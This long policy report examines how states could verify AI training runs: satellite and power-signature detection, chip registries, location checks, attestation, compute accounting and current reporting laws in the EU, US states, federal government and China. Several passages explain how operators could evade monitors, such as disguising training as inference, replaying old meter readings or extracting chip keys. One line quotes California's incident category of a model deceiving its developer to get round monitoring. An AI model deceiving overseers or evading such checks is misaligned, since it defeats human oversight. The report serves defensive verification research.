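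Epoch AI uses sales data to fill gaps in its satellite work. When it does not know which chips are in a building, it infers them from what the owner was buying at the time, assuming chips go into use about three months after their sale. For example, if a Microsoft data centre was operating by the second quarter of 2025, Epoch AI assumes it contained Nvidia's B200 chips. This is a sensible guess, but a government would want firmer evidence before accusing another of a violation.

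Estimates of the world's total AI computing power are of limited help in finding a particular training run. Epoch AI puts the total at the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips. A 1 per cent error in that figure would be 200,000 chips, enough for several large training runs at once. The total also doesn't show who uses the chips. OpenAI, one of the largest users, accounted for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025.

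### How large is a run of 10^26 FLOP?

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10^26 FLOP on chips like those in the earlier example, which each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about what an H100 manages in practice. The number of chip-hours is then:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours

With 30,000 chips, the run takes about 96 days. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and network, the cluster draws 42 megawatts and uses about 97 gigawatt-hours over the run.

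The largest data centres can draw much more power than that. Colossus 2 was the largest in September 2026, with an estimated 946 megawatts of IT power. By November, Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site had overtaken it with about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. The table compares runs of different sizes with New Carlisle, assuming each had to finish in 96 days on the same type of chip.

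| Training compute | Chip-hours | Chips needed | Power | Share of New Carlisle's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 6.9 million | 3,000 | 4.2 megawatts | 0.4% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 69 million | 30,000 | 42 megawatts | 4% |
| 10^27 FLOP | 694 million | 300,000 | 420 megawatts | 40% |

An outside observer would have little chance of noticing the 10^26 run at New Carlisle. Epoch AI's estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time, so the site's real capacity could easily be 300 megawatts lower than the estimate, a difference of seven times the power of the run. The estimates are also of the power a site can draw rather than the power it is drawing, and a large site may serve many users at once.

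The developer could instead use a separate 42-megawatt building. This is less than half the size at which Epoch AI normally begins to track a data centre in the United States, so the building itself might escape notice. A run of 10^25 FLOP could fit in just one of the 20 halls planned for the data centre in Ajman, each of which would have 5 megawatts of power.

Data gathered from outside are more useful for the largest runs. Few sites in the world could supply 420 megawatts to one project for three months, and observers could list most of them. The list would show who could carry out such a run, but not whether anyone had started one. It would need frequent updating because, according to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

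### Can electricity use reveal a training run?

A site's total electricity use gives a rough upper limit on its computing. If analysts know which chips the site has, they can convert energy into FLOP, as Wasil and colleagues propose. In the example above, 97 gigawatt-hours corresponds to 10^26 FLOP. But analysts cannot tell training from inference using the total alone, and older chips would have done less computing with the same energy.

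The pattern of a data centre's electricity use contains more information than the total. During training, thousands of chips work on the same step together. They use a lot of power while computing and less while exchanging results, in a cycle that repeats about once a second. Chips that serve customers receive requests at irregular times, so they have no such common rhythm. *Monitoring Oscillations from Large Data Centers* (Jenkins, 2026), a blog post for the US Department of Energy, contrasts the tightly coordinated cycles of AI training centres with the steadier demand of ordinary data centres.

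In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested whether these differences are large enough to identify training. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and measured the current 10 million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 openly available language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. The models were small by current standards, with 4 to 21 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

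A computer program then sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work. It was right 97 per cent of the time on models it had not seen before. The clearest sign of training was the step in which the chip updates the model's parameters, which does not happen in inference. The processor is quieter during this step because the step depends mostly on the speed of the chip's memory.

Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four ways of disguising training as inference, each of which slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. They tested the program on each disguise after it had learned from examples of the others. It detected at least 99 per cent of the recordings of disguised training for three of the four disguises, and 48 to 88 per cent, depending on the model, for the hardest to detect. Adding a rule for that disguise raised the rate to at least 98 per cent.

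These are good results for one chip in a laboratory, but a data centre would be a harder test. If 3 per cent of readings were wrong, probes on 30,000 chips would misclassify about 900 of them in any five-second period. An auditor could combine readings over time, but that would help less if an unusual program caused the same mistake repeatedly. The study also covers only one type of chip.

The probe would have to belong to the auditor, because an operator could otherwise alter its readings. Somebody would therefore have to enter the data centre, open the equipment and clamp a probe to each chip or to a sample of them. Gargiulo and Kulp expect the regulator would probably also need to monitor the site continuously. Counters built into the chips avoid this work. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested such counters and found them about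 as accurate, at 98.2 per cent, but the operator controls the software that reads them.

The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*, published in September 2026, cites the electricity study as an early result and argues that Australia should develop such methods. Australia has no frontier developer to protect and already hosts 21 facilities of the test-ban network, the third most of any country. The article proposes voluntary trials in working data centres, which would be a good test of the laboratory result.

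A meter on a building's main power supply would be less intrusive than thousands of probes. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that follows the roughly once-a-second cycle even when its speed drifts. The meter would have to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second, because the high and low parts of the cycle start to cancel out over longer periods. Ordinary electricity meters, which often record use every 15 or 30 minutes, are far too slow.

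When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a data centre that was not training a model would set off about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined the readings over a whole day, which cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.1 per cent. A day of readings still detected 87 per cent of runs that used the best disguise they found. In small experiments, that disguise nearly doubled the compute needed for training.

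However, all of the power readings came from a computer model rather than a real data centre. Some harmless programs have a similar rhythm and would set off the detector. Operators also have ordinary reasons to smooth their power use. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes software that gives chips small tasks whenever training pauses, to prevent sharp drops in demand. In the simulations, the detector still worked when the pauses were filled, but real equipment may behave differently.

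A training run may also be harder to detect at a large site. In the simulations, the run accounted for at least a fifth of the AI power behind the meter, but at New Carlisle the 10^26 run would account for about 4 per cent. A single meter at the site's entrance might therefore measure too much other power use to reveal the run, and the auditor might need one for each building or hall.

Kimpson and colleagues' meter could stay outside the computer rooms, and perhaps an electricity company could install it at a substation. The host government would still have to agree, and somebody would have to protect the meter from tampering. A site with its own gas turbines would also need meters on those. Wasil and colleagues mention that a state could obtain another's grid data through espionage, but the spying state would be unlikely to share the data with every member of a treaty.

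For now, outsiders can observe a large data centre but not the training run inside it. The run has a physical signature, but detecting it requires an instrument much closer to the chips than a satellite is.

### Compute is a weakening guide to capability

Even an accurate FLOP count would reveal less about a model than it used to. Compute thresholds assume that a model trained with more compute is more capable and possibly more dangerous. This was always an approximation, and recent evidence from Anthropic shows that it can be a poor one.

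In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Some of these models advanced the frontier, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, whose comments were reported in Chinese in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish also said that outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute Anthropic used, and that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms. In his view, compute remains an important basis for AI research but tracks the frontier less closely than people expected.

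The disclosure was also an unplanned test of outside observation. Researchers had good estimates of the size of Anthropic's data centres but still misjudged how much compute its training runs used. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute on the forum LessWrong, had guessed that one series of Claude models took the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s to train. After the disclosure, he cut his estimate to about 25,000.

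In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), another LessWrong user called the news "really bad" for proposed agreements that rely on verifying compute. If a capable model needs fewer chips, more unmonitored clusters could train one. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. If a capability once took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and new methods are three times as efficient, it still takes 10^26. His argument suggests that a threshold can remain useful as algorithms improve, as long as somebody keeps lowering it.

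Better algorithms account for only part of the fall in the compute needed to reach a given performance. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, a developer in 2025 needed about one forty-fourth of the compute needed in 2019 for the same performance. The experiments used at most 10^19 FLOP, so the gains for frontier models may be quite different. Satellites and power meters cannot detect improvements in a text collection.

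Efficiency gains also make the physical signal smaller. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 10^25 in a little over two years. Training it over 96 days would then require about 4 megawatts instead of 42.

Developers can also split a training run across several sites. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and that developers who reach this limit may add more chips or divide the work among more clusters. An observer watching one site would see only part of a divided run, and would have to know which other sites were training the same model before adding up their compute.

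Companies also measure progress by pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Outsiders learned this only because OpenAI published the figures, which it had measured on its own private code. Loss is also an incomplete measure because, as Kaplan points out, it does not reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and work as assistants.

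Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a regulatory threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the level it had earlier supported as a starting point in California. McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research. The lower threshold would cover more of the important models but make outside monitoring harder. A training run at that level would need only about 3,000 chips for three months, and an observer with satellite images and customs records would probably never detect it.

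## Could instruments inside data centres supply the missing signal?

States would have to agree to create a signal for AI training runs, whereas a nuclear explosion shakes the ground whether or not anyone has agreed to measure it. Data-centre owners would fit meters, record what their chips did, and send some of that information outside the data centre.

Some of the instruments researchers have proposed are much closer to use than others. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 of them into four grades: deployable now, near-term (needing engineering but no new science), in need of research and development, and speculative. The ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of checks, including features built into chips, devices attached to chips, and methods that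 rely on people. With several layers in place, a cheat would have to defeat more than one.

### Where are the chips?

The simplest record is a registry that lists each AI chip with its owner and location. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests counting the chips first, starting from either the factories or owners' declarations, which inspectors would check. Cameras, or devices on the chips, would then show whether any had left. Scher and Thiergart expect this to be more reliable than searching for secret data centres, because the supply chain for chips is narrow and developers can spread a training run over many sites.

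Inspectors could start counting almost immediately with current technology, according to MIRI, which published the work. The difficulty is political, because inspectors would need to enter the data centres.

A registry gives an upper bound on how much computing could be done, but does not measure how much is done. All members could see national totals without learning much about any one company.

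Remote location checks could keep the registry up to date between inspections. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so:

greatest possible distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply after one millisecond means the chip is at most 100 kilometres away. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem more distant, but cannot make the signal travel faster. However, an owner who extracted the key could copy it to an ordinary computer near the server and move the chip anywhere. Scher and Thiergart call this the main security problem, and the designers of current chips did not plan for an attacker with a government's resources.

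The method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to identify the country but not to tell neighbouring data centres apart. The method also does not show who is using the chip, and the user may be a customer on another continent.

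The American chip company Nvidia already offers such checks. Its Fleet Intelligence software uses signal delays and measurements from servers to assess whether chips are at authorised sites (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would make the software compulsory for companies outside the United States that rent out its chips, but gave no date for the requirement. The software covered more than 100,000 chips by then, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026). This is a small share of the world's AI chips.

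Congress is close to requiring something similar. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by 4 December 2026, House and Senate leaders had agreed to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, though the act was not yet law. It would require either location tracking or stock checks for advanced AI chips sent to other countries, under rules set by the Commerce Department.

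The Chip Security Act might not produce a continuous signal, though. A March 2026 version, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the department up to a year to act and lets it accept periodic on-site audits instead of electronic checks. Rehman objects that owners who know when the auditors are coming can move chips beforehand.

A related American rule has been in force since 19 November 2026, but it concerns who uses the chips. It requires data centres abroad to have a licence to supply more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, according to Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*.

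The chip industry's trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the act in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the act, says Nvidia's staff privately told him that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's decision to impose its own software weakens the industry's objection. But the chips covered so far belong to customers who chose to install the software, so they are a poor test of whether it would catch a smuggler.

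Nvidia's customers keep these records for audits by the US government, and other governments have no right to see them. China would also have little reason to trust an American company's tracking software, which does not cover Huawei's chips. A shared registry would require each country that makes AI chips to contribute its own list and let the others check it.

### How hard are they working?

Cloud companies already record each customer's chip-hours, chip type and power use for billing and fraud detection. Ansari rates these records as deployable now for monitoring. However, each company's records cover only its own machines, and a developer that owns its chips may not appear in any of them. A shared system could collect the total chip-hours at each site from every provider, without customers' names.

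Chips also contain their own counters, which on the H100 can track arithmetic operations, memory use and traffic with other chips. Researchers used similar data from an MIT computing cluster to identify AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. The operators in that test were not trying to hide anything, unlike those in the more recent experiments with disguised training.

Engineers designed the H100's counters for debugging, and the chip's built-in software gives access to them. For this reason Ansari considers them the weakest kind of meter against a determined cheat and describes two stronger designs:

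- Thousands of small security blocks, spread across the chip, each count down an allowance of authorised computing. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up at most half a per cent of the 80 billion on an H100. The blocks back each other up, but all of them are physically exposed.
- A separate "guarantee processor" sits in a sealed case with the AI chip and watches every instruction and all the data that go in and out. One case is easier to protect than thousands of blocks, but everything then depends on it. Nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.

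In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version of the guarantee processor in under two years, and then fit it to existing chips. In April 2026 Ansari still graded on-chip metering as needing research, citing a lack of working prototypes. The estimate Ansari uses is 18 months to four years for development, then another four years until enough chips have the meters. If serious work had begun that April, the meters would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034. The plan is practical today because chip manufacturing is concentrated in so few companies, which may no longer be true by then.

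Ansari thinks it may be enough that nobody can open a meter without leaving a trace, even if the meter can be broken into. The IAEA's seals work on the same principle.

A shared system could start without this hardware. One suggestion is to begin with publicly funded computing clusters, which would publish the readings from their chips and truthfully label each period as training, inference or something else. Switzerland's Alps cluster, with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips, would be a natural candidate. Its operators train Apertus, a model whose weights and training data are already public, so they have few commercial secrets.

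Volunteers of this kind would provide useful readings even though they are not the developers anyone is worried about. The best tests so far come from single chips in a laboratory or from simulations, so researchers need labelled data from large clusters to find out whether the methods work there. Unlike almost everything else in this field, these readings could go to every state from the first day.

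### What travels between the chips?

When thousands of chips train a model together, they must repeatedly combine the changes each has calculated for the model's parameters. If a model has 100 billion parameters and each change takes up 2 bytes, one full set of changes is 200 gigabytes. A chip that answers users mostly sends out text, which takes up a few kilobytes per page.

Scher and Thiergart propose to exploit this difference by rewiring data centres so that chips work in groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and a slow one to everything outside. If the slow connection carried 10 megabytes a second, a full set of changes would take more than five hours to leave the group. In normal training, the chips send a full set about once a second.

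A group of chips could still train a small model by itself. At the speed in the earlier examples, 128 chips would need about seven and a half months to reach 10^24 FLOP, the upper limit in MIRI's draft agreement. The size of the group therefore limits how large a training run is practical.

The method needs only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see any code. But the owner would have to accept the rewiring and let inspectors confirm that nobody had added a faster cable. Developers are also learning to train with less communication between chips, which would make the limit less effective. In the later stages of training, models spend much of their time attempting problems, which looks a lot like ordinary inference.

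Inspectors could also measure the traffic without restricting it. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* lists network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable, among the tools that some verification schemes require. Keeping the copied traffic could expose the model, but a tap could instead record only the volume of traffic over time. This would produce something like a seismogram, which experts in any country could analyse.

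### What program is running?

Unlike these instruments, attestation can identify the model, in a limited way. A secure part of the chip calculates a short fingerprint of the loaded program and model, signs it with its secret key, and sends it to a verifier. Changing even one number in the model would change the fingerprint.

A model fingerprint could support some of the claims that Amodo wants to make checkable, such as a company's claim that it is running a specific model that has passed certain tests. MIRI suggests using fingerprints to catch a developer that submits a weaker model for testing than the one it puts into service. But a fingerprint shows only whether two models are the same. A member state that received one would also need a test report for the same model to learn anything about its size or dangers, and it still would not learn what neighbouring chips were doing.

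Basic versions of the technology already exist, including Nvidia's Confidential Computing. Fleet Intelligence also relies on attestation, which Nvidia supports only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, according to Voltgrid News. That excludes the many older chips still in use. MIRI doubts that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced government.

The verifier also has to trust whoever put the key in the chip. Chinese officials would rely on Nvidia's keys, and American officials on Huawei's. A signed statement from a chip may therefore be much weaker evidence for a rival government than for a customer.

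### Does the log match the work?

The most thorough method is what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. A data centre logs everything its chips do, auditors check the log, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden training run.

Suppose a site has 30,000 chips of the kind in the earlier examples, which gives about 69 million chip-hours in 96 days. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take all of them, so auditors could rule one out by confirming a small part of the log. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take 10 per cent, so they would have to account for more than 90 per cent of the hours, and with MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, more than 99 per cent. A developer could also divide a run among several sites, so the unexplained hours at different sites have to be added together.

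The log itself is only the operator's word. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) makes the general point that reports by developers do not replace outside verification. To test the log, auditors would pick some entries at random and run the same work again on computers they trust. If a share *f* of the entries is false and they re-run *n* of them, then:

chance of finding a false entry = 1 − (1 − f)^n

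A hidden run of 10^24 FLOP would use 1 per cent of the site's chip-hours. If false entries made up the same share of the log, 300 random checks would find at least one 95 per cent of the time. This assumes that re-running a false entry always exposes it and that the log covers every chip on the site.

Re-running even a small sample requires the developer's code, data and model, which a developer least wants to hand over. Scher and Thiergart propose doing this in a data centre that all sides trust to keep them secret, and admit that this is a lot to ask. Every state could receive the results, perhaps as a statement that 300 of 300 samples matched the log, even though the underlying material could never be shared that widely.

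### What each instrument could give to all members

The final column of this table is a judgment about how sensitive the data are. No agreement has settled the question.

| Instrument | Who must agree | Readiness | What every state could receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Chip makers, owners and host states | Inspectors could start now | Number of chips by country, perhaps by site |
| Location checks | Chip makers and owners | In use, but a government could probably defeat them | Share of registered chips confirmed in the right country |
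| Cloud records and existing chip counters | Cloud companies and chip owners | Available now, but easy to falsify | Total chip-hours by site |
| Tamper-evident meters | Chip makers, owners and host states | Years of development needed | Total FLOP by site |
| Network limits and taps | Owners and host states | Limits need minor changes to existing technology | Volume of traffic over time |
| Attestation | Chip makers and developers | Available on some chips, not secure against governments | Fingerprints of approved models |
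| Re-running samples | Developers, owners and host states | Needs a data centre that all sides trust | Number of samples that matched |

Total FLOP and traffic volume are the entries closest to the test-ban network's raw data, because members could analyse them themselves. With attestation and re-running, members would mostly have to accept someone else's comparison.

These instruments fit roughly into the three approaches that Shih and colleagues describe in a paper the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November 2026. Inspections and audits are oversight-based, attestation and re-running are proof-based, and registries, meters and network limits are infrastructure-based. Shih and colleagues also consider how the United States and China could conduct research on verification that both would trust. Such research may matter as much as the choice of method, because neither government is likely to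 accept a sealed device that only the other understands.

### When a sensor goes silent

An AI agreement could copy the test-ban treaty's list of stations almost directly. An annex would name each data centre, the number of chips in it and the instruments it must have. Members could then work out what share of registered chips the system covered, but not what share of all chips, because the total would leave out any chip that was never registered.

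In both systems the host can switch a sensor off. In August 2019, after an explosion at a missile test site in northern Russia, several Russian radionuclide stations stopped sending data for some days. The gap made news because outsiders knew the stations should have been transmitting. It did not show what had exploded, but stations in other countries were still running and could look for traces. If a meter in a data centre stops, there is usually no other instrument that can take over the measurement.

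A silent meter is stronger evidence of cheating when meters at honest sites rarely fail. Suppose a member state thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a site is hiding a forbidden run, and assumes that a site hiding one would certainly turn its meter off. If meters at honest sites are silent 12 per cent of the time, about as often as the primary seismic stations were in 2024, a silent meter raises that estimate to only about 8 per cent. If they are silent 1 per cent of the time, it raises the estimate to about 50 per cent. More reliable meters therefore make it harder for a site to hide a run by turning its meter off.

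Ordinary meter failures could also conceal a training run. If 12 per cent of the meters at the 30,000-chip site were out of order, the operator would have 3,600 unmonitored chips, enough for a run of 10^25 FLOP in about 80 days. One answer is to count every chip-hour without a meter reading as unexplained in the site's accounts. Operators would then have good reason to repair broken meters quickly or invite an inspection, and no official would have to decide whether a fault was deliberate.

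Silence means much less if reporting is voluntary, because an owner who stops reporting may have lost interest. It also means little during a regional power cut or network failure, unless the instruments store their readings and send them later.

A careful cheat would probably keep sending old readings from a quiet month rather than let a meter go silent. To prevent this, the data centre that runs the monitoring system could send each meter a new random number every few minutes and require the meter to sign it together with the current reading, so an old recording would contain the wrong number. The operator could still feed the meter false inputs, for instance by clamping a power probe to the wrong cable, so someone would have to visit occasionally to check that each instrument was still attached to the right machine.

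## What must AI companies already report, and who receives it?

AI companies already have to give governments some of the data that a shared system would collect. The European Union requires companies to give notice when they train a large model, and both the EU and California require them to report certain serious incidents. In China, companies must file details of chatbots and similar services with the internet regulator. But each report goes to one government, which usually has to keep it confidential, and no law requires that government to share reports with the rest of the world.

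These laws cover training runs and incidents much better than they cover chips. None of the main laws requires a company to report regularly where its chips are and how heavily it uses them.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to requiring the training-run record described earlier. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The cluster of 25,000 chips in the earlier example would reach the threshold in about 12 days. According to the Act's preamble, developers plan such runs well in advance, so the notice should often be due before the model crosses the threshold.

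The notice only has to show that the model meets the threshold. The developer can also use it to argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The technical documentation that the developer must keep contains more useful data, including the total FLOP, the training time and the known or estimated energy use. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can ask for this documentation, and so can national authorities. Only officials with access to it could compare the energy figure with satellite estimates of a data centre's capacity.

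Developers of these models must also report serious incidents to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. An incident is serious if it leads to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Act requires these reports "without undue delay". The Code of Practice, which was published in July 2025 and which companies can voluntarily sign to help show they comply, sets specific deadlines. A company has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. It then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The reports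 cover the chain of events, the harm, the model's part in it and the company's response. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, but it has the same duties under the Act and must show in some other way that it meets them.

These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models put on the market before August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but it did not propose changing the dates for large models.

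EU officials must protect trade secrets in what they receive, but the Act allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. The agreement can be bilateral or multilateral, so a monitoring treaty could perhaps serve as one. The other laws described here have no comparable clause. The EU clause permits sharing but does not require it, and the recipient has to be a regulator, which many countries do not yet have for AI.

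### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP, including any later fine-tuning. Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

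The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers four situations:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (its parameters), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
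- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke the behaviour.

Only the last of these can apply before anyone is harmed. The report need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of the model. An expert in another country would struggle to reconstruct an incident from the report, even with permission to read it.

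Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The act's fines, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to these developers. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents but do not face these fines if they fail to do so. Members of the public can also report incidents through the same confidential portal, which is described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

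The reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office or the state's attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, after considering trade secrets and national security. The law does not mention foreign governments.

California's threshold may also exclude some of the most capable models, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below it. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents with models below the threshold but does not require it. The EU's threshold, a tenth as high, would cover more of these models. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions. It must consider whether someone other than the developer could verify that a model is covered, which is usually not possible at present.

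New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul approved the first version on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, according to the law firm Davis Polk. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that she signed the final version on 27 March 2026.

New York uses the same definition of a critical safety incident as California but gives developers only 72 hours to report one. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has happened, or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Large developers can face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

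The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* lets the new office pass reports to "other governmental entities" at its discretion, and does not define the phrase or limit it to American agencies. A foreign government could therefore ask for a report, though a state financial regulator would probably consult the federal government before sending one abroad. The office will also publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed the required disclosure statements, which other countries could use to identify companies to watch.

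Both states can accept a federal reporting scheme in place of their own if it is at least roughly as strict. New York would still receive a copy of each report, but California might not, because the federal scheme would not have to require companies to report to the state.

### The US federal government

The US government had a broader reporting rule for about 15 months. An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 required developers to notify the government before very large training runs and to share safety test results, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*. The threshold for most models was 10^26 FLOP.

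The order also required owners of clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second to report each cluster's location and computing power. That threshold is about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at their theoretical top speed, so the sites of 25,000 or 30,000 chips in the earlier examples would have been exempt. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finalised its plan for quarterly reports.

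The current arrangement dates from an executive order of 2 June 2026. The order gave agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary framework under which developers would work with the government before releasing frontier models, according to the lawyers Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026). Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that developers would give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its public release. The order also set up a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity.

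The White House met the deadline but would not disclose the framework's contents or which companies had seen it, Constantin (2026) reported on 3 August in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The most detailed public account may be a Chinese one, 高 (2026), *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, which describes a 4 August meeting where officials discussed the framework with more than a dozen companies. The framework covers models based on their ability to carry out or defend against cyberattacks, but the exact threshold is classified. Models whose weights anyone can download are exempt for now.

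The word "voluntary" may also be misleading. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two of its models, according to one news report. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the same reporter that a company cannot really refuse once the White House sees a national security risk. The US government may therefore know a good deal about unreleased models, but other governments do not know what it asks for or receives.

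Two other federal arrangements rely on companies' consent. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, has agreements with major developers to test their models for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks before release, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment with the White House that focuses on independent audits and internal controls. Duball describes the commitment as a self-regulatory framework in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

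Congress has considered stronger reporting requirements. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a bill introduced on 25 June that would make developers report their models' dangerous capabilities. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, including one that would require incident reports and outside audits, but that none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

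### China

China regulates AI services rather than large training runs. The 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services require a company to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Companies file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, and its provincial offices. In practice, they do this before they launch a chatbot to the public.

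Much of the process concerns what content a model will generate and what it will refuse to generate. For example, a national standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The rules have no compute threshold, so a modest chatbot may need a filing while a much larger model kept inside a laboratory does not. A monitoring system that relied on these filings would receive information about products but could miss the training run for a model that never became a product.

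China sets much shorter deadlines for reporting incidents than the United States does. Since 1 November 2025, the National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures have given operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a fairly serious incident, and most other network operators four hours. An incident counts as fairly serious if, for example, it causes losses of more than 5 million yuan or leaks the personal data of more than a million people. Operators must file a final report within 30 days of dealing with the incident.

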